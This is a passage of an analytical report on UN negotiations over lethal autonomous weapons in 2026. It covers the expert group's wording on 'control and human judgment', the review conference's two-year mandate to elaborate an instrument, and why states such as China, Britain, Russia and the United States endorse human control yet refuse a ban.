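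The change matters because a reader naturally applies "human" to both nouns in "human judgement and control", whereas it applies only to the second in "control and human judgment". Pakistan's delegate warned that the new order "invites the reading" that a machine could control itself. Later in the same debate, Finland's delegate observed that an autonomous weapon's "onboard intelligence and self-control" could abort an attack. A state that wanted to count a weapon's own safeguards as control could do so more easily under the new wording.

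The chair reduced that risk in the next sentence by stating that human beings exercise the control, directly or indirectly. Greece accepted the inversion for this reason. Norway was willing to consider it, provided the paragraphs as a whole still expressed what Norway meant by human control.

That second sentence caused a deeper disagreement. In the chair's version, people could exercise control indirectly provided they determined, from the attack's anticipated effects, that it would comply with the law. Norway objected that this implied a judgment before activation would always be enough, although the duty to take constant care can require commanders to reassess when circumstances change. Pakistan feared that a determination made in good faith could become a substitute for control. Israel objected for the opposite reason, that the clause might require a human determination for each use.

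Ireland proposed that people must also remain able to act on their judgment "throughout the operation of the system". This would have addressed the problem of a ceasefire that begins while a Harpy is in the air. Singapore replied that nobody could do this with an air-defense weapon that has seconds to stop a missile, and Finland noted that every weapon has a point after which nobody can call off the attack. Norway answered that the proposal did not demand constant control, only that people be able to apply a new judgment to the weapon when the law requires one.

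Norway's reading is sensible, but it doesn't fully answer Singapore's objection, because the parties would still have to settle whether the law requires a new judgment during an engagement that lasts a few seconds. That question seems easier to settle for a munition that loiters for two hours.

The United States had shifted somewhat since March and had come to accept "control" as a way of carrying out a judgment. According to Pakistan's delegate, the Americans had suggested that same morning that people give effect to their judgments "through direct or indirect control", including measures taken before use. The adopted phrase also avoids putting "human" next to "control", the combination the United States had refused.

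### The practical measures

The last of the four paragraphs listed what people should actually do. As delegates described the version on the screen, it had four parts:

1. People operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command and control, and assess what the law requires.
2. They can limit the types of targets and the duration, area and scale of the operation.
3. The weapon's mission parameters do not change unless a person makes or authorizes the change.
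4. People can deactivate the weapon or abort its operation.

The ICRC's delegate stressed that the second and fourth measures required only that users *be able* to do these things, and that the text fixed no maximum area or time. A commander could therefore satisfy the second measure with a two-hour search of 100 square kilometers, much as under the Pentagon's directive. The fourth would go further than the directive, which has no such general rule. The four measures did not include operator training, which the group had listed beside the limits in 2023.

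The chair had also removed "number of engagements" from the second measure, on the understanding that "scale" covered it. Denmark welcomed the deletion. Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC asked for the phrase to be restored, and the ICRC said Portugal, Ireland and Egypt had asked for this too. Norway said that limiting how many engagements a weapon can carry out before someone has to reauthorize it is a practical way to keep the results in line with the commander's intentions.

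The cap on engagements was probably the most important deletion for the dispute over how many strikes one human decision may cover. A cap is a middle position between the two original standards, since it would let a swarm strike several times on one order before it needed another. "Scale" could mean the number of engagements, but it could also mean the number of munitions or the size of the force.

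Delegates disagreed about whether the measures were duties. Israel wanted the text to introduce them as steps that states can take "where appropriate", and Canada did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations. Egypt and the ICRC insisted that they were all required. Bangladesh worried that the phrasing turned essential safeguards into options. The chair's opening line made the measures neither mandatory nor optional, which Norway called "quite clever". Pakistan preferred mandatory wording but could accept the chair's version as long as nobody made it explicitly optional.

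### The last two days

On the morning of September 3 the chair presented a revised draft without the paragraph on manufacturing and acquiring weapons that cannot be used lawfully. According to the UN transcript, he deleted the paragraph because some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded like a treaty, and "should" risked weakening duties that already exist. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Switzerland called the remaining text the "minimum substantive basis" for moving forward and warned against diluting it further. South Korea was ready to accept the text as it was.

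The paragraphs on the human role went to an informal meeting that evening. The next day, at the last formal sitting before adoption, the chair read out how the group understood its description of autonomous weapons, according to the United Nations record. The description depends on what a system "is capable of", and the group had rejected proposals to base it on the purpose of the design or the system's primary function. A weapon falls outside the description if it engages a specific group of targets that the personnel have themselves determined, such as a particular formation, but not if they have given it only a category of targets.

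The treatment of formations and categories matches the Pentagon's 2023 directive. The capability test does not, because the directive classifies weapons by what they are intended to do. A drone like the Altius, whose operators are meant to make the final decision, might therefore be semi-autonomous under the directive but autonomous under the UN text.

The chair then suspended the meeting and "stopped the clock", a diplomatic practice that lets talks finish late without formally missing a deadline. The group adopted the report in the early hours of September 5, but the report is officially dated September 4.

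### What the adopted text contains

The report kept the word "control". When the chair presented it to the parties' preparatory committee the following week, he listed among its contents a requirement of control and human judgment to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", a specification of how people exercise them, and relevant measures. The four measures above come from the draft debated during the final session, and the closing negotiations may have changed their wording. But at the last sitting a Turkish delegate still referred to a measure about autonomous functions "within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being", which suggests that at least the third remained.

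Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) gives the fullest account of the cuts. It found the report "significantly watered down" and blamed certain states, including Russia and the United States, for insisting on changes to provisions that had wide support. The final version no longer mentions:

- the design and development of the weapons;
- ethical considerations;
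- predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

Austria complained at the preparatory committee that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" to the table at the last minute.

The chair's summary drops the four technical terms and instead describes a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of the weapons in different circumstances "can be understood". This is weaker than the sentence removed in 2025, which required the effects to be predictable and explainable to the people responsible for using the weapon. A commander can understand that a munition might mistake a civilian truck for a military one, and roughly how often, without being able to predict whether it will do so on a particular launch.

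Human Rights Watch also reported that the text had narrowed from international law in general to international humanitarian law alone. The chair's phrase, "international law applicable in armed conflict", is wider than humanitarian law. It follows a US suggestion that echoes the convention's preamble, and Norway had understood it to include human rights law wherever that applies in war. Neither version covers policing, for which two UN experts had called for meaningful human control in 2016.

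The report has modest legal weight. The group recommended that the parties "consider and endorse" the elements without prejudice to later discussions. Türkiye joined the consensus only after stating for the record that "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. Its delegate added that "must", wherever it appears, reflects only obligations that each state already has. Other governments can read the same words as a step toward a new rule. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that the parties gave themselves two more years to work on an instrument at the review conference in November.

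## What did states decide on binding rules in November 2026?

At their Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from November 16 to 21, 2026, the parties to the CCW gave the expert group two more years to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons. They left open whether it will be legally binding. Most of the governments there had wanted to start negotiating a treaty.

### What governments proposed

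UN Secretary-General António Guterres had long called for a binding instrument by 2026. Human Rights Watch (2025) described 2026 as his date for concluding a treaty, whereas an AP report in the Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), described it as a deadline for starting negotiations. By November, only starting negotiations was still possible. In a video message to the opening session, Guterres asked delegates to "move towards negotiating" binding rules, AFP reported in The Straits Times (*Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'*).

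Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating binding rules and finishing within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarizes the Guardian's reporting. On October 22, a wider Irish-led group of 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, had also asked for a strict negotiating mandate. The group wanted experts to negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and send a draft protocol to that year's meeting of the parties, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The plan was ambitious because the expert group had met for only ten days in 2026, but delegates could work from the elements they had adopted in September.

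The United States proposed five years of work on non-binding guidelines. France sought support for a mix of binding and non-binding measures, according to HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*.

| Plan | Task | Legal status of the result | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | Negotiate a treaty | Binding | One year |
| Irish-led group | Negotiate a draft protocol | Binding | 25 days of talks in 2027 |
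| United States | Develop guidelines | Not binding | Five years |
| Mandate adopted | "Elaborate by consensus" an instrument | Open | Two years |

### "Elaborate" and "negotiate"

A News reported that, under the adopted mandate, the expert group will develop an instrument and then recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate" and that the participants agreed on a different verb, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which translates the new verb as "develop".

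States that negotiate a text normally intend to adopt it. Elaborating a text means working it out in detail, which does not commit anybody to adopting it, but in practice the two can look much the same. The UN committee that wrote the 2024 convention against cybercrime had a mandate to "elaborate" it, and the result was a binding treaty. However, that mandate specified a convention, whereas the CCW's experts have to produce an "instrument", which could be a protocol or a set of voluntary guidelines.

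The group's earlier mandates also suggest that the noun matters more than the verb:

- In 2021 the parties told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", according to the United Nations (2022).
- In 2023 they told it to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", according to the United Nations (2025).
- In 2026 they told it to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument.

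The progress was in what the group was to elaborate, which went from measures to elements and then to a whole instrument. The word "elaborate" was not itself an advance, because the group had already been elaborating for years.

The Dutch government called the 2023 wording "a carefully crafted formula" in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The new mandate also postpones the question of legal status, but the experts now have to recommend an answer.

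The group may not agree on a recommendation, because it works by consensus. If most delegations want a protocol in 2028 and three will accept only guidelines, for example, the group cannot recommend either unless one side persuades the other. It could then submit a text with no recommendation or ask for more time. Even a recommendation for a protocol would need the consent of all the parties.

Thöni said the group's work would clarify "which weapons can be prohibited under international humanitarian law" and which states can only regulate. This resembles the two-tier approach, in which states ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. But if delegates take the quoted phrase to cover only weapons that existing law already rules out, the first tier could contain almost no new bans. Under that reading, it would be hard to include the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target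 people, since the ICRC wants it to apply even to accurate weapons. Thöni's words reached the press through a translation, so they may not indicate how the group will interpret its mandate.

ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) overstated the outcome by reporting that the parties had agreed to open formal negotiations. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) understated it by reporting that they would "start discussing options", but the group has to produce a text.

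### Achievement or missed opportunity?

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that people could also see it less favourably. She argued that the path to a binding instrument is "still open". It was also open before the conference, so the change from elements to an instrument is better evidence that the mandate was an achievement.

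The ICRC (2026) regretted that the parties had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules. Before the conference, it had called on states to draft such rules within a year. It is concerned partly because armies are adopting the technology while diplomats talk. ICRC legal adviser Georgia Hinds told NPR that better technology cannot remove the ethical objection to letting an algorithm make life-and-death decisions. If she is right, two more years of technical work will not resolve this disagreement.

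Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", and its executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, warned that delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk". Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch objected that governments had not established the steps needed to adopt new rules. Her objection is accurate, since the mandate has an end date but no step at which the parties must decide on a treaty.

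### Who blocked a stronger mandate

Every account names Russia, and some name only Russia. On the first day, Russia stopped the conference from adopting an agenda by objecting to the role of observers, who included the European Union and campaign groups. According to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, which relays a report from the German news agency DPA, Russia wanted the observers to speak only at the end, and no other state backed the demand. The conference had to continue in informal meetings. On Thursday, Russia repeatedly asked for changes to the draft report, including to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons.

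Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks, while the American delegates had looked for a way to reach consensus, according to Antena 3's Romanian report *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*. Nakamitsu was disappointed that the dispute over procedure had prevented the parties from reviewing how well they were carrying out the convention at a time of rising civilian casualties.

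Activists quoted by AP accused both Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, and ABC Color named Russia, the United States and Israel as the main opponents of a binding result.

These accounts are compatible, because a government can oppose a treaty without obstructing a meeting, though Russia did both. The United States arrived with a plan for non-binding guidelines and accepted a mandate that leaves a treaty possible, which was a real concession. But the reports contain no evidence that it would have agreed to negotiate a treaty if Russia had stopped obstructing. Under the consensus rule, one objection is enough to block a decision, so Russia's conduct may have spared other governments from objecting openly.

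The European powers' positions are harder to determine. The Guardian's account of the final night, as relayed by Antena 3, lists France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye as preferring a non-binding agreement, but France and Germany had joined the October call for a strict negotiating mandate. France's attempt at a compromise could explain why it appears on both lists, but Germany's position is unclear. The United Kingdom's position is more consistent, since it did not join the October call.

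The opposition seems narrower than it was five years earlier. The Japan Times' *Japan and U.S. block advancement in U.N. talks on autonomous weapons* (2021) listed Japan, the United States, Australia, South Korea, India, Russia and Israel as opposed to starting negotiations at the previous review conference. In 2026 the Guardian reported that NATO and other European states, including Ukraine, as well as China and Iran, supported a new protocol or were open to one. Some of these states were also on its list of those that preferred a non-binding agreement, so being "open" to a protocol evidently did not always imply much support for one.

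### The General Assembly votes

No state can veto a resolution in the UN General Assembly, so the assembly's votes show how opinion is divided. Its resolutions on autonomous weapons are not binding. The First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes all 193 UN members, votes on each draft in the autumn before the full assembly does.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
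| First Committee, November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | For |
| General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | For |
| First Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against |

The number of supporters has barely changed, but the texts they vote for have become stronger. Fox News' *UN revisits 'killer robot' regulations as concerns about AI-controlled weapons grow* describes the 2023 resolution as a call to address the risks. The 2024 resolution set up a May 2025 meeting in New York, which officials from 96 countries attended. The 2026 text called for negotiations.

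The United States changed sides between 2024 and 2026. In 2024 only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against, and in 2026 the United States and Israel joined them. In late 2025 the United States also opposed two resolutions on other military uses of AI, one of them about nuclear command systems, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Its position on autonomous weapons therefore probably reflects a general reluctance to accept UN rules on military AI, as well as any objection to a particular phrase.

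China abstained in 2026. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told AFP that Beijing maintains a "carefully cultivated ambiguity" on the subject.

After the conference, the ICRC urged governments to act on "the call by 163 states" to negotiate an instrument. The other thirty UN members did not vote for the October text. Even if all thirty belonged to the CCW, nearly 100 of the convention's 128 parties must have supported negotiations in October, but in November they could not get the word "negotiate" into the mandate.

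The figure of 163 overstates how many governments were pressing for a treaty on a fixed schedule. Only 50 states joined the October call for a strict mandate, and the ICRC counted more than 70 that supported starting negotiations on a legal instrument. Voting for a non-binding resolution commits a government to very little, so the smaller figures probably better indicate how many would work for a treaty.

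### A treaty outside the convention

Campaigners had considered leaving the CCW long before this conference. When the 2021 review conference also ended without negotiations, Amnesty International UK reported that they thought a separate process might be needed, and compared the situation to the one that led to the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. States concluded both treaties outside the CCW, in 1997 and 2008. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting* describes the General Assembly and regional forums in Latin America and Africa as places where governments have kept up the pressure.

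There are two main ways to do it. A group of willing states could convene its own negotiations, as happened with cluster munitions, or the General Assembly could open negotiations by a majority vote. When Iran, North Korea and Syria used the consensus rule to block the Arms Trade Treaty in March 2013, the assembly adopted the text by a vote within days.

Negotiators outside the CCW would not need American or Russian consent to their wording. They could restore "meaningful human control", which the expert group's drafts had dropped, and ban autonomous weapons that target people. Human Rights Watch says the ICRC, campaign groups and many governments want a treaty to include both.

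The main argument against this route, and for the consensus rule, is that the most important militaries would probably stay out. A treaty without the main producers of autonomous weapons would bind mostly countries that were unlikely to build them. Neither the United States nor Russia has joined the treaties on landmines or cluster munitions. Such treaties can also lose members when a threat grows, and five European states near Russia have recently withdrawn from the landmine treaty.

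This objection is strong but not decisive, because the CCW may never produce a binding rule for those militaries either. A treaty outside the CCW would constrain a significant part of the arms industry if several countries such as France, Germany, South Korea, Türkiye and the United Kingdom joined. These countries develop AI weapons and have not ruled out every kind of agreement. The new mandate makes them less likely to join for now, because it gives them a reason to wait for the experts' recommendation in 2028.

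## How can a state endorse human control and still refuse a ban?

Nearly every government in the Geneva talks accepts that people must control autonomous weapons or exercise judgment over them, yet some of the same governments oppose a treaty that would ban any. These positions are compatible because a promise of human control doesn't settle which weapons to ban, how much control is enough, who decides, or whether new law is needed. China has defined the weapons it would ban so narrowly that hardly any would qualify. Britain has promised human involvement, but the amount depends on the context. Russia insists that each state decide what control means, and the United States and Israel hold that existing law is enough. Several of these governments have also signed voluntary declarations, which create no legal duty.

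### China's five conditions

China proposes a ban in its own papers. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) called on states to prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones, and suggested the 1995 ban on blinding lasers as a model. This resembles the two-tier approach that many treaty supporters favor, but China's list of what makes a weapon unacceptable is unusual:

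- *Lethality.* The weapon carries enough of a payload to kill.
- *Autonomy.* No person intervenes or exercises control at any point in the task.
- *Impossibility of termination.* Once the weapon has started, nobody can stop it.
- *Indiscriminate killing.* The weapon kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- *Evolution.* The weapon learns from its environment and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

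China suggested banning weapons "with all of the five characteristics". If nobody could recall the munition that searches 100 square kilometers for vehicles for two hours, it would have the first three. The ban would still not cover it, because it strikes only objects that match its target profile and does not learn. The requirement that a weapon kill indiscriminately would alone leave the ban with almost no effect, since existing law already forbids weapons that cannot distinguish between targets and few armies would want them.

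An academic article quoted in *China's position on autonomous weapons* traces the five conditions to 2018, when China proposed them while endorsing a binding instrument. Gerald Mako, a researcher affiliated with the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, wrote in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) that China kept the same cumulative test through the 2025 sessions. He argued that the test leaves out a wide range of emerging weapons, many of which China is developing.

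China's paper is stricter about acceptable weapons than this criticism suggests. They must be "always under human control", and people must be able to suspend them at any time. A Harpy that its crew could not call back would fail this condition, but it would not count as unacceptable, because it attacks only radars. China did not explain what should happen to weapons that fit neither category. It also wrote that countries should "decide on their own specific measures", so other governments would have little basis for objecting if China interpreted the condition loosely.

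China argues that general prohibitions could undermine countries' legitimate defense, and that states must settle a definition before they can negotiate practical controls. According to Mako, China said in 2024 that it supported a binding instrument only "when conditions are ripe". China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted that November, proposed stronger national responsibilities and continued consensus-building, but no ban.

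Asking for a definition first is reasonable, because a ban has to specify what it covers. But the expert group agreed on a description of these weapons in September 2026, which removed part of the reason to wait. China's delegate then asked only for a "mutually acceptable mandate", according to the United Nations transcript, and China abstained a month later when the General Assembly's First Committee called for negotiations. China is reportedly open to a new protocol, but it would give up little by accepting one that used the five conditions.

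### Britain's adjustable promise

The British defense ministry's current policy on military AI, published in 2022, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The ministry explained that this could mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its operating parameters beforehand. A commander who launches the two-hour search has set the parameters, so the policy would not clearly rule the search out.

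British officials opposed a ban well before they adopted this phrase. In 2015 the Foreign Office told the Guardian that it saw no need for a prohibition because international humanitarian law already regulated the subject sufficiently. Seminar's *Playing the long game on autonomous weapons* reports that Britain and Australia considered a sweeping prohibition premature, and that no existing weapon was autonomous by British officials' criteria. British doctrine called a machine autonomous only if it could understand a commander's higher-level intent. Under that definition, a government could promise never to build autonomous weapons and still buy the Harpy.

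In late May 2026 the Financial Times reported that British government and military officials were considering whether to relax the restrictions that require people to take part in selecting targets, according to a detailed summary in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος (*Βρετανία*, 2026). Al Carns, the armed forces minister, told the Financial Times that it must be possible to take the human out of the process when necessary, because Britain's adversaries would not operate under the same limits. He added that his position did not contradict official policy and that Britain would keep strict rules on autonomous weapons. The report is evidence that Britain may let AI choose targets in exceptional cases, but not that it has decided to.

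Carns was probably right that he had not contradicted the policy. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) described the proposal as lifting requirements that humans should always choose targets, but "context-appropriate human involvement" doesn't require that. If setting the parameters counts as involvement, a machine may already choose the individual target. A minister can therefore move from human to machine selection of targets without rewriting the policy or explaining the change to Parliament. Article 36 made a similar complaint in 2013 about the promise that British weapons would "always be under human control".

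Britain replies that the right amount of human involvement depends on the situation. Carns pointed out that some British missile systems can already find and engage targets with limited human intervention. That is reasonable for a ship under missile attack, but the policy sets no minimum for weapons used over a city. A government could keep the flexibility at sea and still promise that a person will choose every target in areas where civilians live.

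The policy may come under more pressure. In October, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) wrote in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that the new British government had "doubled down" on its military AI ambitions.

### Control as Russia defines it

In one paper for the expert group, Russia declared itself "committed to the need to maintain human control" over autonomous weapons, however advanced they become. In its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, Russia called such control an important constraint but wrote that the "specific forms and methods" of control should remain "at the discretion of States". It also rejected "meaningful human control" as a concept that has no general relation to law and only politicizes the discussion.

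The submission also lists eight means of control. Some nearly match what the ICRC wants in a treaty, such as limits on target types, limits on the duration, area and scale of use, and timely intervention and deactivation. Others are much weaker, including reliability, testing and control over the manufacturing process. Since states choose among them, a government could in principle claim to exercise human control over a weapon by inspecting it carefully at the factory. Even intervention need not involve a person directly, because it can come from a human operator "or the upper-level control system".

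Russia's definition is narrower still, covering only fully autonomous uncrewed systems "other than ordnance" that carry out missions without any operator involvement. A flying munition that destroys itself on impact is arguably ordnance, so the Harpy and the vehicle-hunting munition could both fall outside the definition. Russia (2018) had already argued that existing highly automated systems should not count as lethal autonomous weapons.

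The legal argument behind this position is coherent. Russia holds that the official who assigns the mission and orders the weapon's use is responsible for it, and must understand how it works. Korzhenyak and Lapikhina (2021), writing in the *Moscow Journal of International Law*, similarly assign responsibility to the person who manages or programs the system and gives the order. Russia adds that autonomous weapons can reduce harm to civilians by avoiding errors caused by an operator's mental or physical state. The rules on responsibility are fairly clear about whom to blame after an attack, but they set no minimum for what that person must know or do beforehand. Austria's delegate warned in September 2026 against "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", which Russia's proposal would produce.

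*No New Rules Needed* (Mako, Lieber Institute, 2026) compares Russia's argument with its conduct in Ukraine. Short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, a 120 percent rise in casualties from 2024. Operators control some Russian drones in real time through a fiber-optic cable that cannot be jammed, so they can abort an attack. According to Mako, Russian forces have used such drones to deliberately hunt civilians.

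This is strong evidence against relying on Russia to apply existing law faithfully. It is also awkward for campaigners, because these operators have about as much control over individual attacks as campaigners could want, and human control protects civilians only if the person in control is trying to protect them.

### Existing law as the answer

At the May 2025 consultation, the United States, Israel and Russia opposed the compromise wording "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to Varella. The American delegates said that it was a new term and that international humanitarian law did not require it. Israel had argued since 2014 that human judgment is already present when people design, test and deploy a weapon. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 5, No. 4* records that in 2017 Israel also considered autonomous weapons too difficult to define at that point. If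 states cannot yet define a weapon and existing law already governs how people use it, they have little reason to write a treaty about it.

The American legal argument starts from the premises that existing law binds everyone who uses an autonomous weapon and that this law does not mention human control. It follows that a treaty requiring human control would be new law, but not that new law is unnecessary. That conclusion also requires the assumption that commanders applying existing law alone will give civilians enough protection against weapons that choose their own targets.

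Pakistan challenged that assumption in March 2026. According to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, its delegation argued that states should judge the proposed safeguards by whether they respond to the challenges of this century, rather than by whether the words already appear in the law. The ICRC also wanted the text to add specific measures for autonomous weapons, not only restate old rules. The 1995 protocol supports both positions, since the parties banned blinding lasers by writing a new rule.

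The United States has responded by proposing a program of work. At the preparatory committee in September 2026, its delegate asked for more time to spell out how existing rules apply and when states should review modified weapons. The delegate also proposed more sessions each year, subgroups on particular legal and technical issues, and voluntary exchanges about national practice. This work would be useful because the law is unclear on basic matters such as how long one attack can last. But clarifying existing law would not stop a state from using a weapon that it believes the law allows, and sharing practice would be optional.

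### Voluntary declarations

Governments that oppose a treaty can also sign a legally nonbinding declaration. The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy on February 16, 2023, at a summit in The Hague. The Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) describes it as an American effort to treat responsible military AI as a shared challenge.

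Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduces the February version's two commitments about the human role. States should "maintain human control and involvement" for all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons. Personnel should exercise "appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment", when they develop, deploy and use military AI, including in weapons. The American drafters were therefore willing to write "human control" when they wanted a firm rule, but chose the Pentagon's more flexible phrase for military AI in general.

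The version that governments endorsed in November 2023 dropped the nuclear clause and the words about human judgment, though it still called for personnel to exercise "appropriate care". It kept a responsible human chain of command and a commitment to train people well enough to make "context-informed judgments" about the systems they use. AGORA's short summary, *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), lists staff training alongside oversight, testing and safeguards. Judgment thus went from something personnel should exercise whenever they use military AI to one of the aims of their training.

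CNAS's *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails* reported 31 endorsing states at the start of November, including Britain, Canada, Australia, Germany and France, but not China or Russia. By the middle of the month, 47 states had joined, according to Vergun's *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (2023).

The Hague summit was also the first in a separate series on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. Each summit has produced its own voluntary text.

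| REAIM text | What it asks of people | Who endorsed it |
|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | Human oversight, and human responsibility for decisions | About 60 states, including the United States and China but not Israel; the hosts did not invite Russia |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | Appropriate human involvement, including measures on judgment and control over force | About 60 states, including the United States and Britain but not China |
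| Declaration of principles, A Coruña, February 2026 | Human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons and clear chains of command | 35 of the 85 states attending, including Britain, France and Germany but not the United States or China |

States can agree on voluntary texts within months, and these texts cover software that recommends targets, which the talks on autonomous weapons leave out. A government that signs one can also point to it when asked why it opposes a treaty. But signing does not seem to replace support for a treaty, since France and Germany endorsed the Political Declaration and later joined the call for negotiations.

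The endorsements also suggest that vague wording isn't always enough to win a government's support. China signed a general text in 2023 but declined a similar one in 2024. The United States signed in 2023 and 2024 but declined in 2026, although the text was not legally binding.

### Does vague wording cause the refusal?

If vague wording were the reason states can endorse human control and still refuse a ban, the states that refuse should accept the vague phrase and resist a more precise one. The 2025 talks allow a rough test. Varella names ten states that took a position in May on "context-appropriate human judgment and control". That November, the *Working paper* (2025) by Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland listed 44 backers of a move toward negotiations.

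| | Supported the phrase | Opposed the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Joined the working paper | Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Germany, Ireland | None |
| Did not join | Australia, United Kingdom | Israel, Russia, United States |

Only Australia and Britain fit the claim, accepting the vague phrase and opposing negotiations. Five states accepted the phrase but wanted negotiations, though Austria and Belgium would have preferred the word "meaningful". The three firmest opponents of a treaty also rejected the phrase. Russia complained that it was subjective and open to different interpretations, although Russia wants every state to interpret control for itself. Ten states at one consultation are a small sample, and China is not among them, but the table gives little support to the idea that vague wording produces the refusals.

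The final session in September 2026 fits the claim better. Russia, the United States and Israel resisted stricter wording but joined the consensus on "control and human judgment" after the group had removed the requirements on predictability and explainability. Yet a week later Russia's delegate told the preparatory committee that its position "remains unchanged" and that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. Russia therefore opposed a treaty both when it rejected the phrase and after it accepted a looser one.

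Some states that did not oppose a treaty also resisted precise wording. Denmark, one of the 44 states behind the working paper, welcomed the deletion of the limit on the number of engagements.

China doesn't fit the claim because its definition is fairly precise. The five conditions leave some room for argument, for example about how much learning counts as evolution, but the main problem is that a weapon must meet all of them, so the ban would cover almost nothing. If meeting any one condition were enough, the definition would still be fairly precise, but the ban would cover almost everything, including any weapon with a lethal payload.

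The American votes in the General Assembly are also hard to explain by the wording of American policy. The Pentagon has used "appropriate levels of human judgment" since 2012, but in 2025 the United States switched from supporting the resolutions on autonomous weapons to opposing them. Since the phrase stayed the same, the change of administration in January 2025 is a more likely cause, although the resolutions also became stronger.

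Britain is the best evidence that vague wording helps a state endorse human control while refusing a ban. It refused a ban in 2015, seven years before it used the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement", but ministers had already made an equally vague promise in 2013. If the government had promised that a person would choose every target, Carns would have had to announce a change of policy in May 2026, whereas he could in fact say that nothing had changed. Vague wording made Britain's position easier to maintain, and perhaps kept the public from noticing how little the government had promised. It is less likely that a clearer promise would have led Britain to support a treaty.

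The wording also let governments describe the September report in very different terms and endorse it without giving up their positions on a treaty. At the preparatory committee, the American delegate praised the "tremendous progress" the report had made on the human element. Panama's delegate regretted that it lacked guidance on how to apply human judgment and control in practice. France read it as confirming that people exercise control over autonomous systems, and supported a mandate to negotiate.

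### The consensus rule, military interest and the law

The consensus rule helps explain why the convention has no protocol, but it is less useful for explaining why particular states oppose one. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, reported that Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots said only about a dozen states oppose a binding instrument. The coalition counts 130 in favor. Under the consensus rule, a dozen are more than enough to prevent a treaty. But Russia, the United States and Israel also voted against negotiations in the General Assembly, so they would presumably oppose a treaty under any voting rule.

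The consensus rule probably does explain much of the vagueness, since each opponent of a strict duty could bargain the text down. Belgium's delegate warned in March 2026 against a "consensus spree" of deleting paragraphs. On this account, the campaigners have cause and effect reversed, because some states refused binding duties first and negotiators then accepted vague wording to keep them in the talks.

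Military interest most directly explains the refusals. Carns justified taking people out of the process by pointing to what Britain's adversaries would do, and China warned that broad prohibitions could weaken countries' defenses. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak outcome in November to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. A government that expects to need these weapons and doubts that its rivals would obey a treaty has a strong reason to avoid even a clearly drafted one.

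But some governments with similar interests want a treaty. According to Stop Killer Robots, some of the states behind the 2025 working paper have declared a military interest in autonomous weapons. France and Germany, which both develop AI weapons, joined the paper. Military interest therefore makes a refusal more likely but not certain. Governments also differ in how much they trust international law to restrain their rivals, and in how much freedom of action they think they would lose under a treaty.

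States genuinely disagree about what the law requires, and this accounts for many of the disputes over drafting. In September, both Israel and Finland objected to strict wording. Finland, which supports negotiations, pointed out that nobody can call off an attack after a certain point. The objection is probably more than an excuse, since a supporter of a treaty raised the same kind of point as its opponents.

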